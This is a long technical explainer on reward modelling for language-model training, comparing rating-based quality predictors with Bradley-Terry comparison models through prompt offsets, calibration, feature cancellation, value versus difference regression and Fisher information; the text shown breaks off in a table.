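A quality predictor's score is a forecast of a rating, so a score of 4 means whatever the annotators' guidelines say 4 means. A comparison model's score has a meaning only beside the score of another response to the same prompt. This is because of the prompt offset. If the scores of all responses to prompt $x$ rise by $c(x)$, the chance under Bradley-Terry that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

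$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x)\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The offset cancels, so no number of same-prompt comparisons can reveal it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that the offset also cancels when annotators rank any number of responses.

Training on ratings does fix the offset of a prompt's scores. If the scores for a prompt $x$ match its ratings on average, adding an offset $c(x)$ to all of them raises the average squared-error loss on that prompt by $c(x)^2/2$, so the best offset is zero.

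The table shows two sets of scores for four responses. Annotators prefer A to B and C to D.

| Prompt | Response | Rating | First scores | Second scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | A: correct, with a useful detail | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Capital of Australia | B: correct | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Summary of a contract | C: misses a key clause | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Summary of a contract | D: gets the main terms wrong | 1 | 1 | 7 |
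| | Average Bradley-Terry loss | | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| | Average squared-error loss | | 0 | 9 |

In the second set, the worst of the four responses scores higher than both correct answers, but this does not increase the Bradley-Terry loss. Comparing B with C would expose the error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, though in practice nearly all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt.

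Real offsets are unlikely to be this perverse. The same weights score every prompt, so a network that has learned to score accurate answers highly on some prompts will probably do so on others. But this can't be checked against the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) advises developers either to normalise the scores or to read them only as rankings. The scores have to be normalised separately for each prompt, because subtracting the average over the whole dataset shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

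### Scores and thresholds

A developer filtering training data wants to know whether each response is good enough to keep. With a quality predictor, the developer can set a cutoff. The regression model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* predicts helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 0 is not helpful, 3 is mostly helpful and 4 is perfectly helpful, so keeping everything above 3 is a sensible rule. With a comparison model, the developer can keep the best response to each prompt, for example out of ten. That rule always keeps one response and discards nine, even when all ten are good or all ten are bad.

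The team's best comparison model gave the responses in RewardBench scores from −33.5 to 2.7. It had started from the weights of the regression model, whose scores range from 0 to 4, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't keep scores within that range. The loss tends to widen gaps between scores, though it may not explain the whole range, because the team also pushed the weights further in the direction that training had moved them. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be the preferred one in its pair as the rejected one, so a reader couldn't tell from that score alone whether the response was good.

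The team describes its regression scores as well calibrated because they usually stay within the range and each level has a stated meaning. Calibration normally also requires scores to match average human ratings, so responses that score 3 should have human ratings that average 3. Training with squared error encourages this because predicting the average rating minimises the error, but only for responses like those in the training data, so a cutoff that works on one policy's responses can fail on another's.

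### Giving a comparison model a zero point

One way to set a threshold for a comparison model is to subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The offset cancels, and $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}))$ is the model's estimate of the chance that people prefer $y$ to the reference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did this for two reward models in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). For harmlessness, the reference was a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". No canned response was suitable for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and used the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference score.

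The threshold depends on how well the starting policy handles the prompt. If the policy fails nearly every time, the 85th percentile of its attempts is still a failure, and a response can score above the threshold without being acceptable.

Developers can also change the question they ask annotators. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every response on offer. The chance that an annotator chooses response $y_i$ is then

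$$P(y_i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}},$$

where the 1 stands for rejection, whose score is fixed at zero. Adding an offset to every $R$ now changes the probabilities, so the data can rule it out. $R(x,y_i)$ is the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything, and a positive score marks a response as acceptable. Acceptable is relative to the prompt, since people tolerate more in a poem than in an answer to a factual question. Equal scores on the two therefore don't mean equal quality.

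Rho and Lee tested the idea on film reviews. With ordinary best-of-N sampling, the system returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses at N = 32 as at N = 1. A calibrated threshold, which lets the system return nothing, cut these failures by 70%. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* annotators had a similar option, "Neither response is valid", but the team excluded those labels from training, even though they were the only preference labels that recorded anything about absolute quality.

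Rho and Lee also warn against rebalancing the data when rejections are rare, because this moves the zero point. Suppose annotators see one response at a time and reject 10% of them, and a developer resamples the data until half the labels are rejections. Every score falls by about 2.2. A response that 80% of annotators would accept should score about 1.4 but now scores −0.8, which wrongly implies that most annotators would reject it. The same shift occurs in a quality predictor trained on thumbs up and thumbs down.

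### When the offset matters in policy training

Adding an offset $c(x)$ to the scores does not change which policy is best, with or without the KL penalty. It adds the average of $c(x)$ over prompts to the expected reward, and that average is the same for every policy. The offset can only affect how an algorithm reaches the best policy.

With some algorithms it has no effect at all. Suppose the policy writes $k$ responses to a prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's score with the average of the others:

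$$A_i=r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r(x,y_j).$$

The difference $A_i$, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of $y_i$. An offset adds $c(x)$ to both the first term and the average, so it cancels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained its best policy this way, with four responses per prompt, so it didn't matter that the reward model's scores went down to −33.5.

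The offset does affect the updates if the algorithm subtracts an average taken over different prompts. In the table above, the first set of scores averages 3 over the four responses, and the advantages of A, B, C and D are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The second set averages 6, and the advantages become −1, −2, 2 and 1. With these advantages, an update would make both correct answers less likely and both bad summaries more likely.

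Over many samples these errors average out, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to one and an update can't raise them all, but they still add noise, which slows training. A quality predictor has the same problem. Even with the first set of scores, which match the ratings exactly, C has a negative advantage although it is the better summary. The policy doesn't affect which prompts it is given, so even a real difference in average quality between prompts doesn't help it improve.

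Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, subtracts a learned estimate of the average score for each prompt. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that two reward models that differ only by an offset can lead PPO to make different updates, even with the same random seed and batch. Until the estimate has learned the offset, every response to a prompt gets too much or too little credit. Their algorithm avoids this by using the difference between two responses' scores. In a dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred their algorithm's responses to PPO's 57% of the time, but the two algorithms differ in other ways, so the offset may account for only part of that result.

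Non-linear operations on the scores do more lasting damage. If a developer caps scores at 5 to keep training stable, C and D in the second set both become 5, and the policy can no longer learn which is better. Developers also combine several reward models to guard against the errors of any one, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median or minimum of several comparison models' scores is meaningless if their offsets differ. Suppose one model's scores for a prompt are all 6 points higher than another's. The minimum will nearly always come from the second model, so the first will have almost no effect. A plain average is safe because it combines the models' offsets into a single offset for each prompt.

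Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty, $\eta\,(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, to the loss on each pair, which pulls the average of the two scores towards zero. This makes scores from different models comparable, but it doesn't make them absolute, because a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones are both centred on zero. They note that models trained on labels for single responses don't need this adjustment.

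### How large a difference is

The offset cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, the remaining gap is based on how often annotators prefer one response to the other, so it does not necessarily show how much better that response is. If a share $P$ of annotators prefer the first response, the gap is $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$.

| Share preferring the first response | Score gap |
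|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states the assumption behind this. The difference in quality between two responses varies randomly, following a logistic distribution centred on the gap between their scores, and the preferred response is the one with the higher quality in that comparison. Scores are therefore measured in units of this random variation. When people judge consistently, a small difference in quality produces a large score gap. For example, nearly everyone prefers a text without a glaring spelling mistake to the same text with it, so the gap is large even if the mistake matters little.

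Training a policy on pairwise-comparison scores rewards even differences that few readers would care about. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider one response that beats a good reference response 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. The scores differ by 2.3, so with a KL weight of 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten. They instead train on $\log\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, which flattens out once a response comfortably beats the reference and reduces the factor of ten to 1.01.

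Annotators can also agree for reasons other than quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats choices as a mixture of the difference in quality, how much attention annotators give it, and their defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or short answers. Choices alone aren't enough to separate the three. A consistency test for Bradley-Terry checks whether the log-odds add up: if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 2. But a steady preference for short answers passes this test perfectly, even though it can put the worse response first.

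### Trade-offs between prompts

The scale of the scores matters most when a policy can improve on one prompt only by getting worse on another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that pairwise comparisons can't settle such trade-offs. In their example, Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and Model B has slightly better spelling and style on two other prompts. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is far better if people value the medical correction at 100 and the other two improvements at 0.2 each.

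Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always pick the better of two policies from comparisons alone. Suppose one policy is better on one prompt and a second policy is better on another. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm will pick the same policy for both, and one of them gets the wrong policy. This happens because comparisons don't provide a common scale across prompts. The prompt offset isn't the cause, since Whitfill and Slocum also prove that adding an offset never changes which policy has the higher average score.

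The theorem assumes that people always choose the response they consider better. Bradley-Terry assumes that they sometimes don't and derives a scale from their disagreements, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out such a scale. The remaining question is whether people agree more when the difference between two responses is more important. Whitfill and Slocum give a counterexample. Almost everyone will prefer correct health advice to dangerous advice, and almost everyone will prefer a text without a spelling mistake to the same text with one, so the two improvements get about the same score gap. They add that most datasets contain only one label per pair, which isn't enough to calculate the percentage of people who prefer each response. This objection is weaker, because a network can pool many similar pairs.

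To measure importance directly, researchers asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five annotators. The annotators reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better response. The amounts look sensible. For example, annotators gave a high amount, 6.34 on the normalised scale, for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures, and a low amount, 0.13, for a somewhat more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

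In the most direct test, annotators chose between two policies that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the right policy in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices alone did so in 83%, a statistically clear difference. With full-scale training, the two methods ranked held-out pairs about equally well (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair counted in proportion to its price, training on the amounts did better, at 56.7% against 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, as one would expect from a method that gives more weight to other differences.

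Some of the other evidence is weaker. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices, but Bradley-Terry scores are in log-odds rather than money, so mismatched units may explain part of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution across the dataset, which they count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution only for repeated judgements of the same pair, and the gap in scores within each pair can follow any distribution across the dataset.

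### Ratings as measurements

The payments measure the difference between two responses, as "slightly better" and "much better" do, but more finely. They leave the prompt offset undetermined, just as ordinary choices do, so none of this is an argument for rating responses one at a time. Whitfill and Slocum also reject ordinary rating scales, because a response rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1.

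Squared error treats every step on the scale as equal. Going from 1 to 2 may turn harmful advice into useless advice, while going from 4 to 5 may add a little polish, but a policy trained on the ratings gains the same reward for either. Suppose one policy's responses to two prompts get a 1 and a 5, and another's get two 3s. Their averages are equal, but the second policy is better if the steps at the bottom of the scale matter more than those at the top, and worse if they matter less. The ratings don't show which steps matter more, so which policy scores higher depends on the numbers the developer chooses for the five levels.

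A five-point scale also limits how much more one improvement can count than another. The largest, from 1 to 5, counts only four times as much as the smallest, but in Whitfill and Slocum's example, the medical correction mattered 500 times as much as a stylistic one. Ratings would still reflect this difference better than pairwise choices, since dangerous advice should get a 1 and a spelling mistake perhaps a 4, but they would greatly understate it.

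Annotators also don't normally rate how much a prompt matters. They judge how well a response answers its prompt, so a wrong answer about a drug dose and a wrong answer about a film's release date can both get a 1. Money has a wider range and equal steps, but these payments were hypothetical. Putting annotators on one scale also meant dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that everyone cared equally strongly overall. A developer who wants medical errors to count for more than trivia errors can also give medical prompts more weight in training, whichever kind of label the reward model was trained on.

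## The features each model learns from

A reward model can learn to prefer correct answers only if something in its features distinguishes them from wrong ones. Developers once designed these features by hand. Later they took features from pretrained networks with frozen weights, and today they usually fine-tune the whole network. Models trained on ratings and models trained on comparisons have both used all three kinds of features, but they differ in which part of the features affects training.

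### Features designed by hand

Translation researchers trained quality predictors on hand-built features long before RLHF existed. *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure* (2004) describes an early one, fitted to a very small set of human-annotated translations. Specia, Shah and colleagues (2013) released *QuEst*, software that calculates 80 to 123 features for a translation, depending on the languages. Some features measure how hard the source sentence is to translate, such as its length and the number of possible translations of its words. Others measure how fluent the translation is, such as its probability under a language model. Others measure how closely the translation matches the source, such as the ratio of their lengths. The software can calculate up to 48 more features if it has access to the translation system's internal data.

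Specia and colleagues used support vector regression, a standard method at the time, to predict human ratings of how much editing a translation needed. On an English-to-Spanish dataset with 1,832 training sentences rated from 1 to 5, the average error was 0.68 points with a standard set of 17 features and 0.67 with all 80. Picking the best 17 for that dataset reduced the error to 0.65, so most of the 80 added little. The organisers of WMT's *Shared Task* on quality estimation, an annual contest, kept the standard 17 as their baseline from 2012 to 2017.

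Models trained on comparisons can learn from the same kinds of features. In *Comparative quality estimation*, Avramidis (2012) split human rankings of German-to-English translations into pairs and trained classifiers to predict the better translation in each. The features included sentence length, grammar-checker results and the number of verb phrases in the translation relative to the source. The best classifier ordered about 65% of pairs the same way as the human judges.

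*Ranking vs. Regression in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Duh, 2008) tested regression and ranking on the same 12 features, mostly measures of word overlap with a human reference translation. The rank correlation with human judgements was 0.24 for regression and 0.25 for ranking. The correlation for ranking rose to 0.42 when Duh added features that compared the translations of a sentence with each other, such as whether a translation had the highest overlap in its group. Duh concludes that the choice between ranking and regression matters little without such features. But the regression model was never given these features, though it could have used them too. The improvement therefore comes from looking at several candidates together, as with the pairs of images in *ReinDriveGen*, and not from ranking.

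### Features from a neural network

A pretrained network supplies features, so nobody has to design them. LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, wanted to find attractive pictures among billions. It used CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. LAION left CLIP's weights unchanged and fitted a linear model to predict from the embedding how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. The first version needed only 5,000 rated images, and it worked well enough that LAION went on to select subsets of 8 million and 120 million images.

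ArmoRM, which is trained on ratings, keeps its language model frozen. Comparison models can use frozen features too. *ReinDriveGen* does this with images, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* trains classifiers on text embeddings.

Training with frozen features takes little computation because a developer can run each response through the network once, store the features and fit the head separately. However, the head can only combine what the features already contain. Fine-tuning the whole network removes this limit because training on the labels also changes the features, but it takes much more computation.

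Even with fine-tuning, a reward model's performance depends heavily on the features its network starts with. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters into reward models. They trained each model once with Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2-Preference and once by regression on HelpSteer2's ratings, both times with a linear head on the last hidden state. Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best model of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3 to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families reliably improved on Llama. Earlier training also matters, as a reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, compared with 84.2 for one built on a version already trained to follow instructions.

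The kind of label therefore doesn't determine where the features come from or whether the network's weights stay frozen, but it does affect the head. A quality predictor needs the intercept $b$ to put its scores on the rating scale, while a comparison model doesn't need one.

### What cancels in a comparison

A linear head trained on comparisons learns only from feature differences, as its gradient showed. The example below uses three features: prompt difficulty, response length in hundreds of words, and whether the response is correct (1) or not (0). The last column gives the average human rating. The example uses differences between ratings instead of choices so that both methods get the same information.

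| Prompt | Response | Difficulty | Length | Correct | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Easy | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Hard | C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Hard | D | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| | A minus B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| | C minus D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |

A linear regression on the four ratings fits them exactly:

$$\text{rating}=4-0.5\cdot\text{difficulty}-0.5\cdot\text{length}+2\cdot\text{correct}.$$

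The two differences give two equations. If $w_L$ is the weight on length and $w_C$ the weight on correctness, then $w_L+w_C=1.5$ and $2w_L+w_C=1$, so $w_L=-0.5$ and $w_C=2$, the same weights as before. The differences don't determine a weight for difficulty, because the difficulty column contains only zeros. A model can choose between A and B or between C and D without that weight, but it can't predict that C, the better answer to the hard prompt, gets a lower rating than B, the worse answer to the easy one.

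Features cancel only if they depend on the prompt alone. If a fourth feature multiplies difficulty by length, it is 16 for C and 8 for D, so the difference is 8. A comparison model can therefore learn that length matters more on hard prompts. The hidden state of a language model mixes information from the prompt and the response, so it is likely to contain many combinations like this.

*QuEst* includes examples of features that would cancel in a pairwise comparison. Two of the highest-ranked features across its datasets were the average number of possible translations of the source words and the share of source words that had appeared in the translation system's training data. These features help predict ratings because systems translate unusual sentences badly. But they have the same value for every translation of a sentence, so by themselves they can't help anyone choose between two translations.

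With fine-tuning, the same cancellation affects every weight in the network. If changing a weight would raise both responses' scores equally, the Bradley-Terry gradient for that weight is zero. Squared error can train the network to recognise hard prompts and score all their responses lower, but the Bradley-Terry loss provides no gradient towards doing so.

Cancellation can also be an advantage. If the features in the table did not include difficulty, the differences would still give weights of −0.5 for length and 2 for correctness, but a regression on the four ratings would give −1.4 and 3.35. The hard prompt has longer responses and lower ratings, so the regression attributes part of the effect of difficulty to length. For a correct answer that is 300 words longer than an incorrect one, the regression's score gap is $-1.4\times3+3.35=-0.85$, so the incorrect answer scores higher. With the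 difference weights, the gap is $-0.5\times3+2=0.5$, so the correct answer scores higher.

### The same rewards with two losses

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, work out when learning from differences helps and when it hurts. Both of their methods use the same numerical rewards, so only the loss differs. A dataset has $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ responses each, which makes $N=N_xN_a$ rewards in total. *Value regression* fits a function $f$ to the rewards by minimising the average of $(f(x,y_j)-r_j)^2$. *Value difference regression* takes every pair of responses to the same prompt and minimises the average of

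$$\Big(\big[f(x,y_j)-f(x,y_k)\big]-\big[r_j-r_k\big]\Big)^2.$$

Unlike ordinary comparisons, these pairs record how much better one response is than the other.

The main assumption is that the true reward has two parts,

$$r^*(x,y)=f^*(x,y)+b^*(x).$$

The first part, $f^*$, is a function that the model can represent. The second, $b^*$, is a prompt offset that can be any function of the prompt, even one the model can't represent. In the table above, the effect of difficulty is such an offset once the features no longer include difficulty. With human ratings, $b^*$ could be the leniency of an annotator who rated every response to a prompt. Subtracting the ratings would not remove the leniency if a different person rated each response.

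Lee and colleagues measure how well each method recovers the differences between responses to the same prompt. They subtract each prompt's average from both the predicted and the true rewards, then take the mean squared error of what remains. If this error is at most $\gamma^2$, picking the response with the highest predicted reward loses at most $2\gamma\sqrt{C-1}$ in average true reward compared with always picking the best response. $C$ is large when some responses that the model might pick are rare in the data. For example, if every response the model might pick had at least a one in ten chance of appearing, $C$ would be at most 10 and the loss at most $6\gamma$.

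They first analyse a model that picks from a finite list of candidate functions. The error bound for value regression includes twice the squared error of the best candidate, which doesn't shrink with more data. The bound for difference regression has no such term. Another of its terms, which grows with the size of the rewards, is smaller by a factor of $N_a$, the number of responses per prompt, so with eight responses it is an eighth as large. They also construct a case in which value regression keeps making bad choices no matter how many prompts it trains on, while difference regression almost always chooses perfectly once it has enough prompts.

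### Which method is better with linear models

The results are less one-sided for a linear head with $d$ features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and given enough prompts, the error of value regression is at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{blk}}\,d}{N_x}+\frac{\varepsilon_z\,d}{N_x^2}+\frac{\sigma^2d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2\,d}{N^2},$$

and the error of difference regression is at most

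$$\frac{\sigma^2d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2\,d_C}{N^2}.$$

In the first bound, $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the best linear fit to the rewards. The terms $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{blk}}$ and $\varepsilon_z$ measure how that misfit interacts with the features. All three are zero if the features can represent the prompt offset. If they can't, $\varepsilon$ remains even with unlimited data. Difference regression avoids all three terms because the offset cancels.

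The remaining terms come from noise and limited data. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward noise, and $R$ is the largest possible size of a reward. $d_C$ counts the independent directions in which responses to the same prompt differ, so it is never larger than $d$. $\alpha_0$ measures how far the most extreme feature vector is from typical ones, and $\alpha_C$ measures the same for feature differences. A large value of either means the features rarely vary in some directions, so a few unusual examples provide most of the information about those directions.

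$\alpha_C$ can be much larger than $\alpha_0$, so the second bound is not always smaller. When the features fit the rewards perfectly, a sharper analysis replaces $d$ in value regression's noise term with a number no larger than $d_C$. Value regression can then have less error because it uses the level of every reward as well as the differences.

Lee and colleagues give two examples in which one of these geometric quantities becomes arbitrarily worse than the other. The first has one prompt and two possible responses. A single feature equals 1 for the common response and 2 for the rare one, which appears with probability $p$. The reward is an unknown weight times this feature, plus noise. Value regression learns about the weight from every reward, but difference regression learns only from pairs that contain both responses, since otherwise the feature difference is zero. About 2% of pairs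 contain both when $p=0.01$. As $p$ shrinks, $\alpha_0=2/\sqrt{1+3p}$ stays below 2, but $\alpha_C=1/\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$ grows without limit, reaching 7.1 at $p=0.01$. By the usual least-squares formula, difference regression's estimate of the weight then has more than 100 times the variance of value regression's.

The second example reverses the result. One feature is 1 for a rare kind of prompt, which appears with probability $p$, and 0 for all others. The other feature is +1 or −1, depending on the response. Value regression has to estimate a weight for the first feature from very few prompts, but this feature cancels in difference regression. As $p$ shrinks, $\alpha_0=\sqrt{(1+p)/(2p)}$ grows without limit, while $\alpha_C$ stays at $\sqrt2$. A large $\alpha_0$ weakens the guarantee here more than it worsens the choices, because the weight on a prompt feature doesn't affect which response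 scores higher, so the practical harm is probably smaller than in the first example.

In both bounds, the terms with $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_C$ shrink with the square of $N$, so they matter most in small datasets, while a misfit in value regression matters however large the dataset is.

### A test with simulated rewards

Lee and colleagues checked this trade-off in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight sampled responses per prompt. The possible responses were the eight corners of a cube, and the side a response was on determined its quality. For each prompt, responses from one side were far more common in the data, though not necessarily better. The parameter $\delta$ set the chance that a response came from the less common side, and $\beta$ set the size of the prompt offset relative to real differences in quality. The features couldn't represent the offset.

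The table shows the regret of value regression minus the regret of difference regression. Regret is the average reward lost by not choosing the best response, so a negative number means value regression did better.

| Chance of the less common side ($\delta$) | No offset | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
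| 0.02 | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| 0.20 | −0.000 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | −0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Without an offset, value regression did better at every setting, but by at most 0.004 unless the data contained only one side for each prompt ($\delta=0$). Even a moderate offset gave difference regression an advantage of more than 0.004. At $\delta=0$, difference regression failed because no pair showed which side was better, but value regression could still infer which side was better from the reward levels of different prompts.

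The overall variety of the responses didn't explain the result. In a second simulation, one side was again rare ($\delta=0.02$) and there was no offset, but quality depended on a different coordinate, which varied freely among the responses to each prompt. Both methods then had a regret of 0.0003. A model can learn about correctness from differences only if the data contain both correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt, however much the responses vary in style.

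Developers don't usually know how large the offset is, so Lee and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the two losses, with the weight that best predicted reward differences on held-out prompts. The weighted average did about as well as the better of the two methods whenever both sides appeared in the data. It did worse when one side was missing, because the held-out differences couldn't reveal the problem either.

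### A test with language-model features

A larger test used frozen features from a real language model. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets covering chat, maths, coding and summarisation, and generated 1,000 responses to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They averaged the model's final hidden states over each response, which gave 3,072 features. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models and ArmoRM supplied the rewards in separate runs. The researchers fitted linear heads on 800 prompts, using between 2 and 512 labelled responses per prompt, with a penalty on large weights whose strength they tuned separately for each method. Each head then picked one of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts.

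Difference regression had significantly lower regret with all three sources of rewards when each prompt had at least 64 labelled responses.

| Source of the rewards | Reduction in regret from using differences |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 13.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 24.0% |

This is good evidence that differences can help when the same prompts have many labels, but weaker evidence about human labels. With 512 responses per prompt, the training set has 409,600 rewards, whereas HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt and UltraFeedback has four. The labels also came from reward models, which score the same response the same way every time, unlike human raters. Labels from the Skywork models may also have given difference regression an advantage, because Bradley-Terry training leaves their prompt offsets undetermined. That can't explain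 the whole result, since the improvement was largest with ArmoRM, which learned mainly from ratings.

This test also doesn't show why difference regression did better. Lee and colleagues leave testing the assumption $r^*=f^*+b^*$ on language models to future work. They also leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the winner of each pair.

They did try the Bradley-Terry loss in a small test on maths problems, where a reward model guided a search through possible solution steps. The labels were estimates of how often each step led to a correct answer. A regression model learned to predict these estimates, and a comparison model learned to predict which of two steps had the higher estimate. Both used frozen features from a 7-billion-parameter coding model. With a linear head, the search solved 16 of 100 problems using the comparison model and 15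 using the regression model. With a small neural network as the head, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. These differences could easily be due to chance.

### Selecting features with comparisons

Comparisons can also help decide which features to use in the first place. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's hidden state as a combination of a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and people can often recognise a concept in it. *SparseRM* selects directions and trains a reward model in four steps:

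1. Run preferred and rejected responses through a frozen language model and the autoencoder, and record which units are active at the last token.
2. Subtract each unit's frequency of activation on rejected responses from its frequency on preferred ones.
3. Keep the 128 units that most favour preferred responses and the 128 that most favour rejected ones.
4. Measure how strongly each hidden state points in those 256 directions, and train a small head on the results.

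The subtraction in step 2 removes prompt features, just as a comparison loss does. A unit that is active for every response to a hard prompt is active equally often in preferred and rejected responses, so the method doesn't select it. Choosing units by their correlation with ratings could well select it, because responses to hard prompts tend to get low ratings.

Liu, Li and colleagues trained *SparseRM* on about 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, SafeRLHF contains safety comparisons, and Red-Teaming contains attempts to provoke harmful answers. The team kept Gemma-2-9B-it frozen and trained only about 130,000 parameters. The competing reward models, adapted with a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning, had between 39 million and 108 million trainable parameters. *SparseRM* was the most accurate on TruthfulQA and beat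 most of the competing models on the other two datasets.

The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs for different ways of giving the head its features.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the selected units | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

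The selected directions preserve nearly all the useful information in the hidden state. But accuracy with random directions is within 3 points, so most of the accuracy comes from the frozen language model rather than the selection. Using fewer than 128 units from each group reduced accuracy, and using more improved it little or not at all.

Reward models that used the selected features trained slightly better policies than those that used the full hidden state. Liu, Li and colleagues had the policy write a good and a bad answer to each question, discarded pairs in which the reward model scored the bad answer higher, and trained the policy on the rest. The final policy scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF with the selected features and 78.7% with the full hidden state, and the gains on the other two datasets were 0.9 and 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that the selected features helped because they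 change less between human-labelled data and the policy's own answers. They found that the two kinds of data looked more alike in the selected features, but such small gains are weak support for this explanation.

They also trained the head with three losses on the same pairs. The margin loss, $\max(0,\gamma-\Delta)$, is zero once the preferred response scores at least $\gamma$ higher than the other. Binary cross-entropy treats each response separately, with a target of 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost.

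| Loss | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | 94.0% | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 86.3% |

Cross-entropy did 5 to 8 points worse than Bradley-Terry. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute this to its use of absolute labels, but those labels came from wins and losses rather than actual ratings. A good response got a 0 if it lost to a better one, and a poor response got a 1 if it beat a worse one. The result shows that treating wins and losses as ratings works badly. A quality predictor trained on actual ratings of the same responses might have done much better.

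## How much one label teaches, in theory

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. It is high when a small change in the number would noticeably change which observations are likely. Information adds up over independent observations, and the best estimate from $n$ observations with information $I$ each has a variance of about $1/(nI)$. One label can therefore replace two labels that each carry half as much information.

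### A difference and its sign

Suppose response A is better than response B by a gap $\Delta$, and a person's impression of the gap is $\Delta$ plus random noise. The Bradley-Terry model corresponds to logistic noise of scale 1. If a developer could record the impression itself as a number, it would carry information of 1/3 about $\Delta$. A comparison records only whether the impression is positive. A wins with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, and the information is

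$$I=\frac{(dp/d\Delta)^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p),$$

because the slope $dp/d\Delta$ of the logistic function also equals $p(1-p)$.

| Gap $\Delta$ | Chance that A wins | Information in one comparison | Share of the 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 75% |
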